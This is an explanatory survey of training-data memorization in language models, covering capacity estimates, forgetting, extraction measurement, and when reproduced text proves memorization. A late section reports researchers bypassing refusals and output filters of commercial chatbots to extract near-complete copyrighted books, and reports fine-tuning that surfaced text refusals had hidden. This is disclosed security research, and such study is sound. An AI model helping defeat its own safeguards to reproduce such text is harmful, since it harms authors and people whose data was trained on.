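*V* is the variance of the true signal, and *J*, its Fisher information, is large when the plausible signals concentrate in a narrow region. For a Gaussian signal, *V* equals 1/*J* and the two bounds coincide. If the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.01, the best predictor's training error is about 1% of the noise variance, so it reproduces the training data almost exactly, including the noise. If the noise has a variance of 100, the error is about 99% of the noise variance, and a predictor that fits the training data more closely does worse on new data.

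When the signal has a simple structure, such as only a few coefficients that matter, 1/*J* is much smaller than *V*, so memorization is necessary only at very low noise levels. Cheng and Barber found no simple rule between the two thresholds. Their results concern the overall fit of a linear model, but they are consistent with Feldman's conclusion that, when labels can be wrong, memorizing helps only if the observed answer is reliable enough.

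In 2024, Attias and colleagues proved that in certain convex learning problems, every accurate learner memorizes on at least some data distributions, meaning that an adversary can identify many of the training examples from the model. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025), Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi asked whether compressing the model could prevent this in one of these problems. They projected its parameters at random onto far fewer dimensions, added noise and projected them back. They proved that this barely changes the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's error on new data and on its training data. No adversary can reliably identify more than a vanishing fraction of the training examples from the compressed model.

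Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) strengthened the guarantee in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*. If an adversary flags 30% of the training examples at least half the time, then for a large enough dataset it must also flag nearly 30% of unseen examples about half the time or more. Its flags are therefore weak evidence that an example was in the training set.

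Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that good generalization does not require memorization in these problems. They explain that this is compatible with the theorem of Attias and colleagues because the theorem applies only to models with bounded parameters, and the parameters of the compressed model can grow without limit. A small generalization gap does not guarantee accuracy, since a model can be equally bad on old and new data, but they also prove a similar result for the error on new data.

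The compression result is consistent with the long-tail argument, because the convex problem has no rare groups whose labels the model must learn from one example. In the language-like task of Brown and colleagues, any compression that discards information about the singletons lowers the best achievable accuracy. The guarantee also allows an adversary to identify a vanishing fraction of people with confidence, which could still be a thousand in a dataset of a million records.

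### What it costs to limit memorization

If the best accuracy requires memorization, anything that limits memorization can reduce accuracy. Regularization and model compression can limit it, as can differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data barely changes the outcome of training. Feldman's inequality gives a minimum for the loss of accuracy. Suppose that training on an example can raise the chance of getting its label right by at most 50 percentage points. With ten classes, a model would guess an unpredictable label correctly 10% of the time without training on that example, so it can get at most 60% of singletons right. A differential privacy guarantee that lets one example multiply the probability of any outcome by at most six sets the same 60% limit.

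He calculates the loss for three populations with Zipf frequencies:

| Groups in the population | Training examples | Best possible error | Added error under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A hospital might train one model on 50,000 patients from a majority population and 10,000 from a minority whose conditions are just as varied. If data on one population does not help with the other, the first two rows of the table apply. The same limit on memorization then lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the minority as for the majority, and the minority would have had higher error even without the limit.

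Feldman cites experiments from 2017 to 2020 in support. Papernot and colleagues reported in 2017 that training with differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST's handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a harder set of photographed house numbers. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot found that the examples private models got wrong were mostly outliers or atypical. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training reduced accuracy more for groups with less data, and Hooker and colleagues found a similar pattern after compressing models.

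These results fit the theory, but they do not show how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. Private training also adds noise that can interfere with learning common patterns, and Feldman expected better methods to recover some of the lost accuracy.

Arpit and colleagues argued in 2017 that memorization is unnecessary, because certain kinds of regularization made networks much worse at fitting random labels but hardly affected their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fit their real training labels nearly perfectly while reaching at most 78% accuracy on new data, so they had memorized a great deal. Only two of the techniques left some real training labels unfitted, and with those two, networks that were less able to fit random labels also did worse on new data.

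Feldman suggests balancing the losses by applying looser limits to the groups that lose most. But this would increase the privacy risk for those groups, and Brown and colleagues point out that unique examples from small groups are the most likely to be sensitive. Collecting more independent examples from these groups would reduce both the error and the need to memorize, but for a rare disease there may be no more patients to find.

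## How much can a model store, and when does it stop memorizing?

Theorems by Feldman and by Brown and colleagues describe how much a learner has to memorize, while experiments are needed to find how much a neural network can memorize. A network has a finite number of weights, so it can store only a limited amount of information about its training data. This limit is its capacity, which researchers measure in bits, a unit that applies to any text.

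### Memorization as compression

The compression approach uses arithmetic coding, which can encode a text in about −log₂ *P* bits if a model gives it probability *P*. A text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 therefore takes about 10 bits.

Morris and colleagues define a model's *unintended memorization* of a text *x* as the number of bits the model saves when a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language, is already available. They estimate it as

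mem(*x*) = −log₂ *P*ᵣ(*x*) − (−log₂ max{*P*ᵣ(*x*), *P*ₘ(*x*)}).

*P*ᵣ is the text's probability under the reference model, and *P*ₘ is its probability under the model being tested. The first term is the text's code length using the reference model alone. The second is its code length when the coder can use whichever model gives the text the higher probability. The score is therefore log₂(*P*ₘ/*P*ᵣ) if the tested model predicts the text better than the reference model, and zero otherwise. The formal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. No algorithm can compute that length, so the score uses code lengths calculated from the two probabilities instead.

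The result depends heavily on the reference model. In the example of 2¹⁰⁰, a reference model that cannot do the arithmetic needs about 103 bits to encode the 31 digits. A model that gives those digits with near certainty then counts as having memorized about 103 bits. If the reference model can work out the answer, the same model counts as having memorized nothing.

This measure requires only two models, while counterfactual memorization requires many. However, in their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger dataset that included the tested texts. If the reference model has also memorized a text, the subtraction removes some of the memorization the score is meant to measure. The score therefore does not estimate how the model would have behaved without the text.

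### Filling a model with random strings

Random strings avoid this problem, because no model can predict them from general patterns. Morris and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits. They trained GPT-2 models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of different sizes, for a million steps each.

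As the dataset grew, the total number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off. For one model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits. Each sequence contains 704 bits, so this is enough to store about 36,000 sequences. A model of this size can memorize a dataset of 10,000 sequences completely, but with a million sequences it would store only about 25 bits of each on average.

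The plateau averaged 3.5 bits per parameter and ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 across models. Morris and colleagues give 3.6 as their overall estimate. They used it to predict how much models would memorize with other sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, and the predictions were off by less than 2% on average.

These models had 16-bit weights. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised their average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing about the data.

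### Why other estimates are lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter by counting the facts that models stored. They trained models on biographies of invented people, which used varied sentences to give each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Given the range of possible values, these details amount to about 47 bits per person, however long the biography is. The estimate leaves out anything the models stored about the wording.

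How much a model stores also depends on how often the data is repeated. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. In the experiment with random strings, the 6.86-million-parameter model would have trained more than 50,000 times on a dataset just large enough to fill it. Most web pages appear in a language model's training data far less often than that.

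Other training text also uses a model's capacity, leaving less for useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven of every eight training tokens were junk, models stored only a twentieth as much about useful facts seen 100 times as they did without the junk. When each useful text started with a special token, they stored half as much. Rounding the weights of trained models to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

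Two other measurements are also close to 2 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports about 2.0 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed language model. This is a lower bound, partly because the training was short. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts until the models recalled every fact, allowing up to 40,000 passes through the data. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest datasets.

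Basareh and colleagues question whether capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. In their largest experiment, 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each vocabulary token and grew with the number of facts. The rest of the network grew much more slowly than the number of facts, but this advantage disappeared when they tuned the training less thoroughly, as earlier studies had done. Their datasets had at most 49,920 facts, and they did not test whether the pattern holds when the vocabulary stays fixed, as it does in ordinary language models.

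The lowest estimate, 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026). Each of their examples had four random tokens and a random label, and they counted only the label, which contains about 7 bits, whereas Morris and colleagues trained and scored their models on whole sequences. Song and Ye also used strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both techniques discourage memorization. Song and Ye did not measure how much each difference contributed, so their figure describes one training procedure and does not refute the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. Every figure here is a lower bound on what the weights could hold, since ordinary training may not use them as efficiently as possible.

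### When the data outgrows the model

A model trained on real text can lower its loss by learning general patterns as well as by memorizing. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, after removing duplicates. As the dataset grew, unintended memorization rose to a peak near the model's capacity and then fell. Loss on unseen text began to improve only when the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, at roughly 100,000 passages.

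This pattern is a form of double descent. In the usual version, a model's error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again as it gains parameters. Traditional statistics predicts the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall. Morris and colleagues instead kept the model the same and enlarged the dataset. Loss on new text rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then dropped quickly once the dataset exceeded it.

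They suggest that a model with enough room can reduce its training loss by storing each passage separately. When it runs out of room, it has to rely on information that many passages share, which also helps it predict new text. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Double descent may matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early prevent it.

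### Does a model have to be full before it generalizes?

Morris and colleagues also connect capacity to grokking, in which a model fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. In their account, models memorize until they reach capacity, and then grokking begins.

Song and Ye tested the role of capacity by training models on modular division, in which numbers wrap around at a prime number, much as hours do on a clock. With the prime 113, they trained on half of all possible problems, or 6,328 examples. Memorizing the answers takes about 43,000 bits, or about 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. Some models with plenty of spare capacity generalized without any delay, though any model well above the required size should have memorized first if models generalized only when they ran out of room.

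Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long models of each size took to learn to solve unseen division problems with how long they took to memorize the same amount of random data. Larger models did both faster, but size sped up memorizing more. Smaller models therefore learned the rule before they could memorize the answers, while larger ones memorized the answers first and learned the rule later, a pattern called grokking.

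Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but typically overestimated it by about 48%. All the models were small, and Song and Ye found that the error changed with the training settings.

The time needed to memorize a dataset depended mainly on how much of the model's capacity the dataset would fill. Song and Ye's fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data to fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 to fill half. A model can therefore learn the rule before it memorizes its training data, even when it has room for all of it.

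Generalization can also come first in language-like tasks. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained tiny models on six-word sentences from an invented language with 60 words. Encoding a sentence takes 35.4 bits with no knowledge of the grammar and 20.9 bits with perfect knowledge of it. A model that encodes a training sentence in fewer than 20.9 bits must have memorized something about that sentence.

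Early in training, the code lengths of training sentences and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. Later, the two larger models encoded training sentences in fewer than 20.9 bits but used more bits for unseen ones. They learned the grammar first, and later memorization made them worse at applying it to new sentences.

Wang and colleagues present their findings as evidence against Morris and colleagues' account. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Morris and colleagues mainly compared trained models across datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed models over time on a single dataset. A model may learn general patterns during training and still memorize a small dataset completely by the end. Still, both 2026 studies show that a model can generalize without first filling its capacity, at least on small artificial tasks.

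### Fifteen trillion tokens in eight billion parameters

Morris and colleagues give the example of a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 29 billion bits,

or about 0.002 bits for each training token. A 400-token letter would get less than one bit on average.

This calculation applies a result from models with at most 20 million parameters to one 400 times larger, and frontier models are larger still. The true average is probably even lower, because most training text is repeated much less than the random strings were, and because the same weights also have to store grammar and common knowledge. Morris and colleagues expect membership inference to fail on typical passages because this average is so low.

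But we can infer little about any particular passage from an average. Suppose a reference model needs 3 bits per token to encode ordinary prose. Memorizing a 50-token passage in full then takes 150 bits, so 29 billion bits would be enough for about 190 million such passages, which together would make up only 0.06% of the training data. A novel of 100,000 tokens would need 300,000 bits, about one hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity, and Ilse Brandt's eight-digit telephone number would need at most 27 bits.

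At the same rate, the full training data contains about 45 trillion bits, more than 1,500 times the model's capacity. That is far beyond the point where double descent occurred in the experiments.

Morris and colleagues found that models memorized random strings fairly evenly, but memorized a small number of passages of real text much better than others. In a model with 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could store, the best-memorized passages were usually those with the rarest words, including stray passages in Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token, even though the dataset contained no duplicates. In ordinary training data, duplicates make memorization even more uneven.

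### When models memorize and forget

A model's memory of a passage also depends on when the model saw it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced single batches of training data at nine points in a training run. The model's loss on a batch fell sharply just after it trained on that batch, then gradually rose back to the level of a model that had never seen the batch.

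*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured this forgetting by inserting single copies of documents into OLMo 2's training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained on the same data without the copy. After 1,000 to 2,000 more weight updates, 68% of the copy's peak effect remained. This fell to 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 updates and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These percentages are upper bounds because the researchers checked the model only every 1,000 updates and so missed the true peak.

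Testing only the finished model would not have revealed this forgetting, because copies inserted early had almost as much effect at the end of training as copies inserted late. The late copies kept up to 82% of their peak effect, against 21% for the early ones, because less training followed them. But the late copies' peak effect appears to have been smaller, probably because updates become smaller towards the end of training.

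Models begin to forget a repeated passage once it stops appearing in the training data. In *Hubble* (2025), models memorized passages more strongly as copies kept appearing, up to 256 in all, and began to forget them after the last copy. Models that saw the passages only early in training scored lower on memorization tests than models that saw them late.

Memorization also seems to depend on the stage of training, not only on recency. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. They suggest that a model at the very start of training may not yet know enough about language to store exact wording. They also note that researchers still cannot reliably predict, without training a large model, which sequences it will memorize.

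In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They took passages that the fully trained models could reproduce and measured how well earlier versions of the same models predicted them. The loss on these passages fell below the loss on comparable passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the one-billion-parameter model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time, so the model was memorizing passages while it was still learning grammar.

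For rare passages, however, the early difference in loss is weak evidence of memorization. Eichin and colleagues defined rare passages as those that appeared at most five times in the training data. If those appearances were spread evenly over training, the model had less than a 5% chance of seeing a given passage in the first 1% of training. Many of these passages may have been easier to predict from the start or resembled other text in the data.

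Eichin and colleagues also examined why some passages need more repetition than others. They compared the weight changes that would improve a model's predictions of a passage with those caused by the rest of the data. For passages that appeared often, the rest of the data tended to undo what the model had stored, so the model needed more copies to relearn them. For the rare passages that the model memorized, the rest of the data had little effect either way, which may be why a few copies were enough.

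This interference was weaker in larger models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found the same for rare tasks. In their simplest experiments, small networks improved each time a rare task appeared, then lost the gain when training on common tasks resumed. Larger networks had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on those tasks changed their weights less, and their gains on the rare task accumulated. Experiments with language models of up to 4 billion parameters gave similar results.

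Larger models may therefore also retain rare text for longer, but Huang and colleagues did not test exact wording, and the largest model Eichin and colleagues studied had 6.9 billion parameters. It is still unknown how long a frontier model retains a passage it has seen only once.

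## How is training text extracted, and how much comes out?

To test whether a model can reproduce a training text, researchers usually take 100 tokens of it, prompt the model with the first 50, and check whether the next 50 tokens it produces match the original exactly. They call this discoverable extraction. They repeat it for thousands of passages and report the share that the model reproduced, known as the extraction rate.

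The tester needs a copy of the training text, both to write the prompts and to check the answers. The test therefore measures what a model can reproduce when prompted with its own training text, which may be more than someone without that text could extract. The test also suits only models that continue whatever text they receive, because a chatbot may reply to the first half of a passage instead of continuing it.

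A match of 50 tokens, or about 38 English words, is unlikely to occur by chance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose this length in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by measuring overlaps involving news articles written after the largest public training sets were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

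### Repeated attempts

Most studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so they need only one attempt per passage. But a single unexpected token can make the test fail. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Given the correct preceding text, the correct token was the most probable at every position in the suffix except the 37th, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore produced a different token there, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. The test counted this as a failure, but a user who sampled each token from the 40 most probable would have received the exact passage 16.2% of the time.

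Probabilistic extraction reports this probability instead of a yes or no. If a model produces the suffix with probability *P* in one attempt, all of *n* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *P*)ⁿ. The probability that the suffix appears at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

With *P* = 0.162, the passage has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in six attempts and a 92% chance in 14. The model in the earlier example gives Ilse Brandt's telephone number a probability of one in 1,000, so a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Nearly all the answers will be wrong, but someone who can check them by dialling needs only one correct answer. The tester can calculate *P* without generating any text, because running the model once on the passage gives the probability of every token in it.

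Hayes and colleagues applied both methods to 10,000 examples from the energy company Enron's emails, which are in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while a very large number of random attempts would extract about 9%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.1% and 16.1%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more with repeated random attempts.

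Greedy decoding can overstate the risk of extraction by someone who tries only a few times. When a passage counted as extractable only if it had at least an even chance of appearing, sampling from the 2.8-billion-parameter model took more than 17 attempts per passage to match the extraction rate of greedy decoding.

### Near-verbatim copies

An exact-match test fails if the model writes "money— that" where the book has "money—that". Near-verbatim extraction allows a few differences, usually measured as the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the original. The probability of extraction is then the total probability of all outputs within, say, five such edits of the original.

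The total probability that a model generates a near copy of a passage is hard to calculate because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token texts differ from a given one in at most two places. A tester could instead generate many outputs and count the near copies, but would need about 100,000 outputs per passage to measure a probability of 0.1% reliably.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model will produce a near copy of a text, using less computation. Beam search builds several continuations at once. This version keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens, and keeps the best 20 of the resulting 800. At the last step it keeps all 800, and the researchers add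 up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. The sum can miss some near copies but includes only outputs the model could produce, so it is a lower bound on the true probability. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

The search works well for memorized text because any continuation with a substantial probability must use the model's most likely token at almost every step. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, and ten such tokens multiply to less than 0.1%. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can therefore contain at most nine such tokens.

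Llama 1 13B had a 14% probability of producing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Including near copies found by a search raised the total probability to at least 72%. Of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, greedy decoding extracted 0.61% exactly and 1.62% with up to five edits. Counting every passage the model had at least a 0.1% probability of producing, a threshold meant to keep false positives rare, raised these rates to 1.42% and 2.57%.

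Exact matching missed more memorized text in larger models. Cooper and colleagues found 76 passages in *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 7B could reproduce only with small changes, and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. Many of the changes were in spelling or punctuation, possibly because the model had trained on several editions of the book.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

A large language model can strongly memorize a few passages even when its average loss is only slightly lower on training data than on new text. Many researchers once assumed that such models would leak little training text because this difference was small (about 10% for GPT-2). Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated a large number of texts with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that looked memorized, for example because GPT-2 gave them an unusually high probability compared with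 another model. With the help of GPT-2's developers, they confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text. Some contained names, telephone numbers and email addresses that occurred in only one training document.

Those 600 texts came from 40 gigabytes of training data, but the researchers had to check candidates by hand, so the count said little about the total. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, turned to the GPT-Neo models, whose training data, the Pile, is public. They prompted the models with passages from the Pile and found three patterns that later studies have largely confirmed:

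- Larger models reproduced more. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the extraction rate by about 19 percentage points.
- Passages that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract, although models also reproduced some that occurred only a few times.
- Longer prefixes drew out more. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix.

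These percentages come from a sample that deliberately included many heavily duplicated passages, so they are much higher than the rates for ordinary training text. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

To test whether larger models complete more passages simply because they predict text better, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did not do noticeably better than smaller ones. Better prediction therefore explains only a small part of the increase.

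The effect of duplication also depends on the text. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) again found that extraction increased with duplication and model size. Models memorized structurally complex passages less often than simple ones when there were few copies, but complexity made almost no difference when there were enough copies.

Unlike the other two factors, prefix length changes only the test. The model holds the same information whether the tester supplies 50 tokens or 450, so failing to extract a passage with a short prefix is weak evidence that the passage is absent from the weights. A longer prefix also requires the tester to already know more of the text, which makes this kind of extraction less useful to an attacker.

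How much training text comes out also depends on how the model generates text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in any order. Given the same prefixes, these models reproduced much less personal information than ordinary language models. They reproduced training text more often when they filled in fewer blanks per step, because each new token could then depend on more of the tokens already filled in.

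It remained unclear whether outsiders without the training data could extract nearly as much. Nasr and colleagues prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the public training data for matches. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output tokens were memorized, and each model produced hundreds of thousands or millions of different memorized 50-token sequences. They first recovered about 590,000 of these sequences from GPT-Neo 6B, then more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. They concluded that earlier attacks had recovered far more training text than anyone had been able to verify.

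The same study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The model appeared to output almost no training data in normal use, but the researchers found an attack that made it do so 150 times as often. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 training examples, which they verified against nine terabytes of web text. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing.

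### Scanning whole books

A model's extraction rate on random passages is a poor predictor of how much of any particular book it has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books in its training data, but it has memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

To measure extraction from individual books, Cooper and colleagues split each one into overlapping windows of 100 tokens. For each window, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the next 50. Each window started ten characters after the previous one, so *The Great Gatsby*, with about 271,000 characters, gives roughly 27,000 windows. The overlap matters because moving the starting point by a few words may change how easily a passage can be extracted.

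They summarized the result as coverage, the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The table gives the coverage of two novels in three models trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
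| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The full study covered 200 books and 14 models. The researchers drew half of the books at random and chose the rest, including popular novels and books by authors suing Meta, the developer of Llama. Most models had memorized little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, had coverage below 2% for most books at the lowest threshold, a probability of 0.1%.

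Popular books tended to have higher coverage, probably because passages from them appear in many other places. For example, the seven largest models had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain quotations that are common online. A model can therefore reproduce part of a book without having trained on all of it.

Models of similar size can memorize very different amounts of the same book, which the book's popularity cannot explain. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B had memorized about 4% and 6%. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3. All the Llama models were trained on it, but newer versions usually memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size, so training choices must matter as well as the presence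 of the book.

Even these figures depend on the length of the prefix. Coverage of *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Some passages in other books could not be extracted however long the prefix was.

The scan supplies the correct text before every suffix, so high coverage does not mean that a user could obtain the whole book. In a harder test, the researchers generated a near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* from its first few words. The model wrote 50 tokens at a time using beam search, continuing from its own output. The researchers intervened only to add the next heading at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop. The result matched the 304-page book with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and most differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that does not represent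 most of the books they tested.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies train their commercial models to decline some requests for copyrighted text, and may also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could still extract long passages from four such models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They chose 13 books, two of them in the public domain, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. As a check, they added a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended.

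The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough to the book's next few words, they repeatedly asked for more. They supplied no further text from the book, so the model had to produce everything after the opening.

A long output will rarely match a book perfectly, and many short phrases will match by chance. The study therefore used a measure called near-verbatim recall. A program finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the output and the book, joins runs separated by only a few words, and discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. Recall is the number of remaining matching words divided by the number of words in the book. If an output shares passages of 9,000, 150 and 60 words with a 75,000-word novel, the program discards the shortest and counts 9,150 words, for a recall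 of 12.2%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request, though Gemini's filters sometimes interrupted the text and the researchers had to work around them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers bypassed their safeguards. These were the largest amounts of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they reported from a single run:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
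|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Most experiments with copyrighted books yielded 10% of the text or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, including *1984* and two in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. For the romance novel *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, extraction failed at the first step with all four models, as it did for the novel from July 2025. A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, and Grok 3 produced about 3,700 words of *A Game of Thrones* with a recall of 1.3%.

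The table does not rank the models by how much they memorized, because the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model to extract as much as possible. For Gemini, small changes in settings made a large difference. The researchers also ran most experiments only once. GPT-4.1's score is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, they extracted more.

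*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gives further evidence that refusals can hide memorized text. It examined GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which refused direct requests for long copyrighted excerpts. After being fine-tuned on some books, the models reproduced verbatim passages from others that were not in the fine-tuning data. The study tested 81 such held-out books. The models must therefore have learned the passages in their original training.

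Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though the researchers do not say their findings were the reason. When the 90 days ended in December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

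## When does reproduced text prove memorization?

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduces almost all of *1984*, memorization is the only plausible explanation. Most claims of memorization are based on much shorter matches, often a single passage of 50 tokens or fewer. In 2025, two studies questioned whether such short matches are good evidence.

Morris and colleagues argue that getting a model to generate a training text doesn't prove the model memorized it, though extraction research commonly assumes it does. The model may instead work out the answer, as it could when asked for the value of 2¹⁰⁰.

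Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model can complete a passage verbatim without having trained on an exact copy of it. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token training passages that the model completed exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages.

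Some of the deleted passages had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others shared shorter runs of words with other documents. A few, such as counting sequences, were simple enough to predict. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that shared only a shorter run of tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the first steps of this experiment on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many of the passages that model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions.

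Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned models on constructed data, such as many short fragments of a target text, until the models could complete the target exactly. No run of the target in the data was long enough to count as a match. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the usual overlap check found no match for a text and still release a model that reproduces it. But making the fragments requires having the text, so the information still reached the model through its training data.

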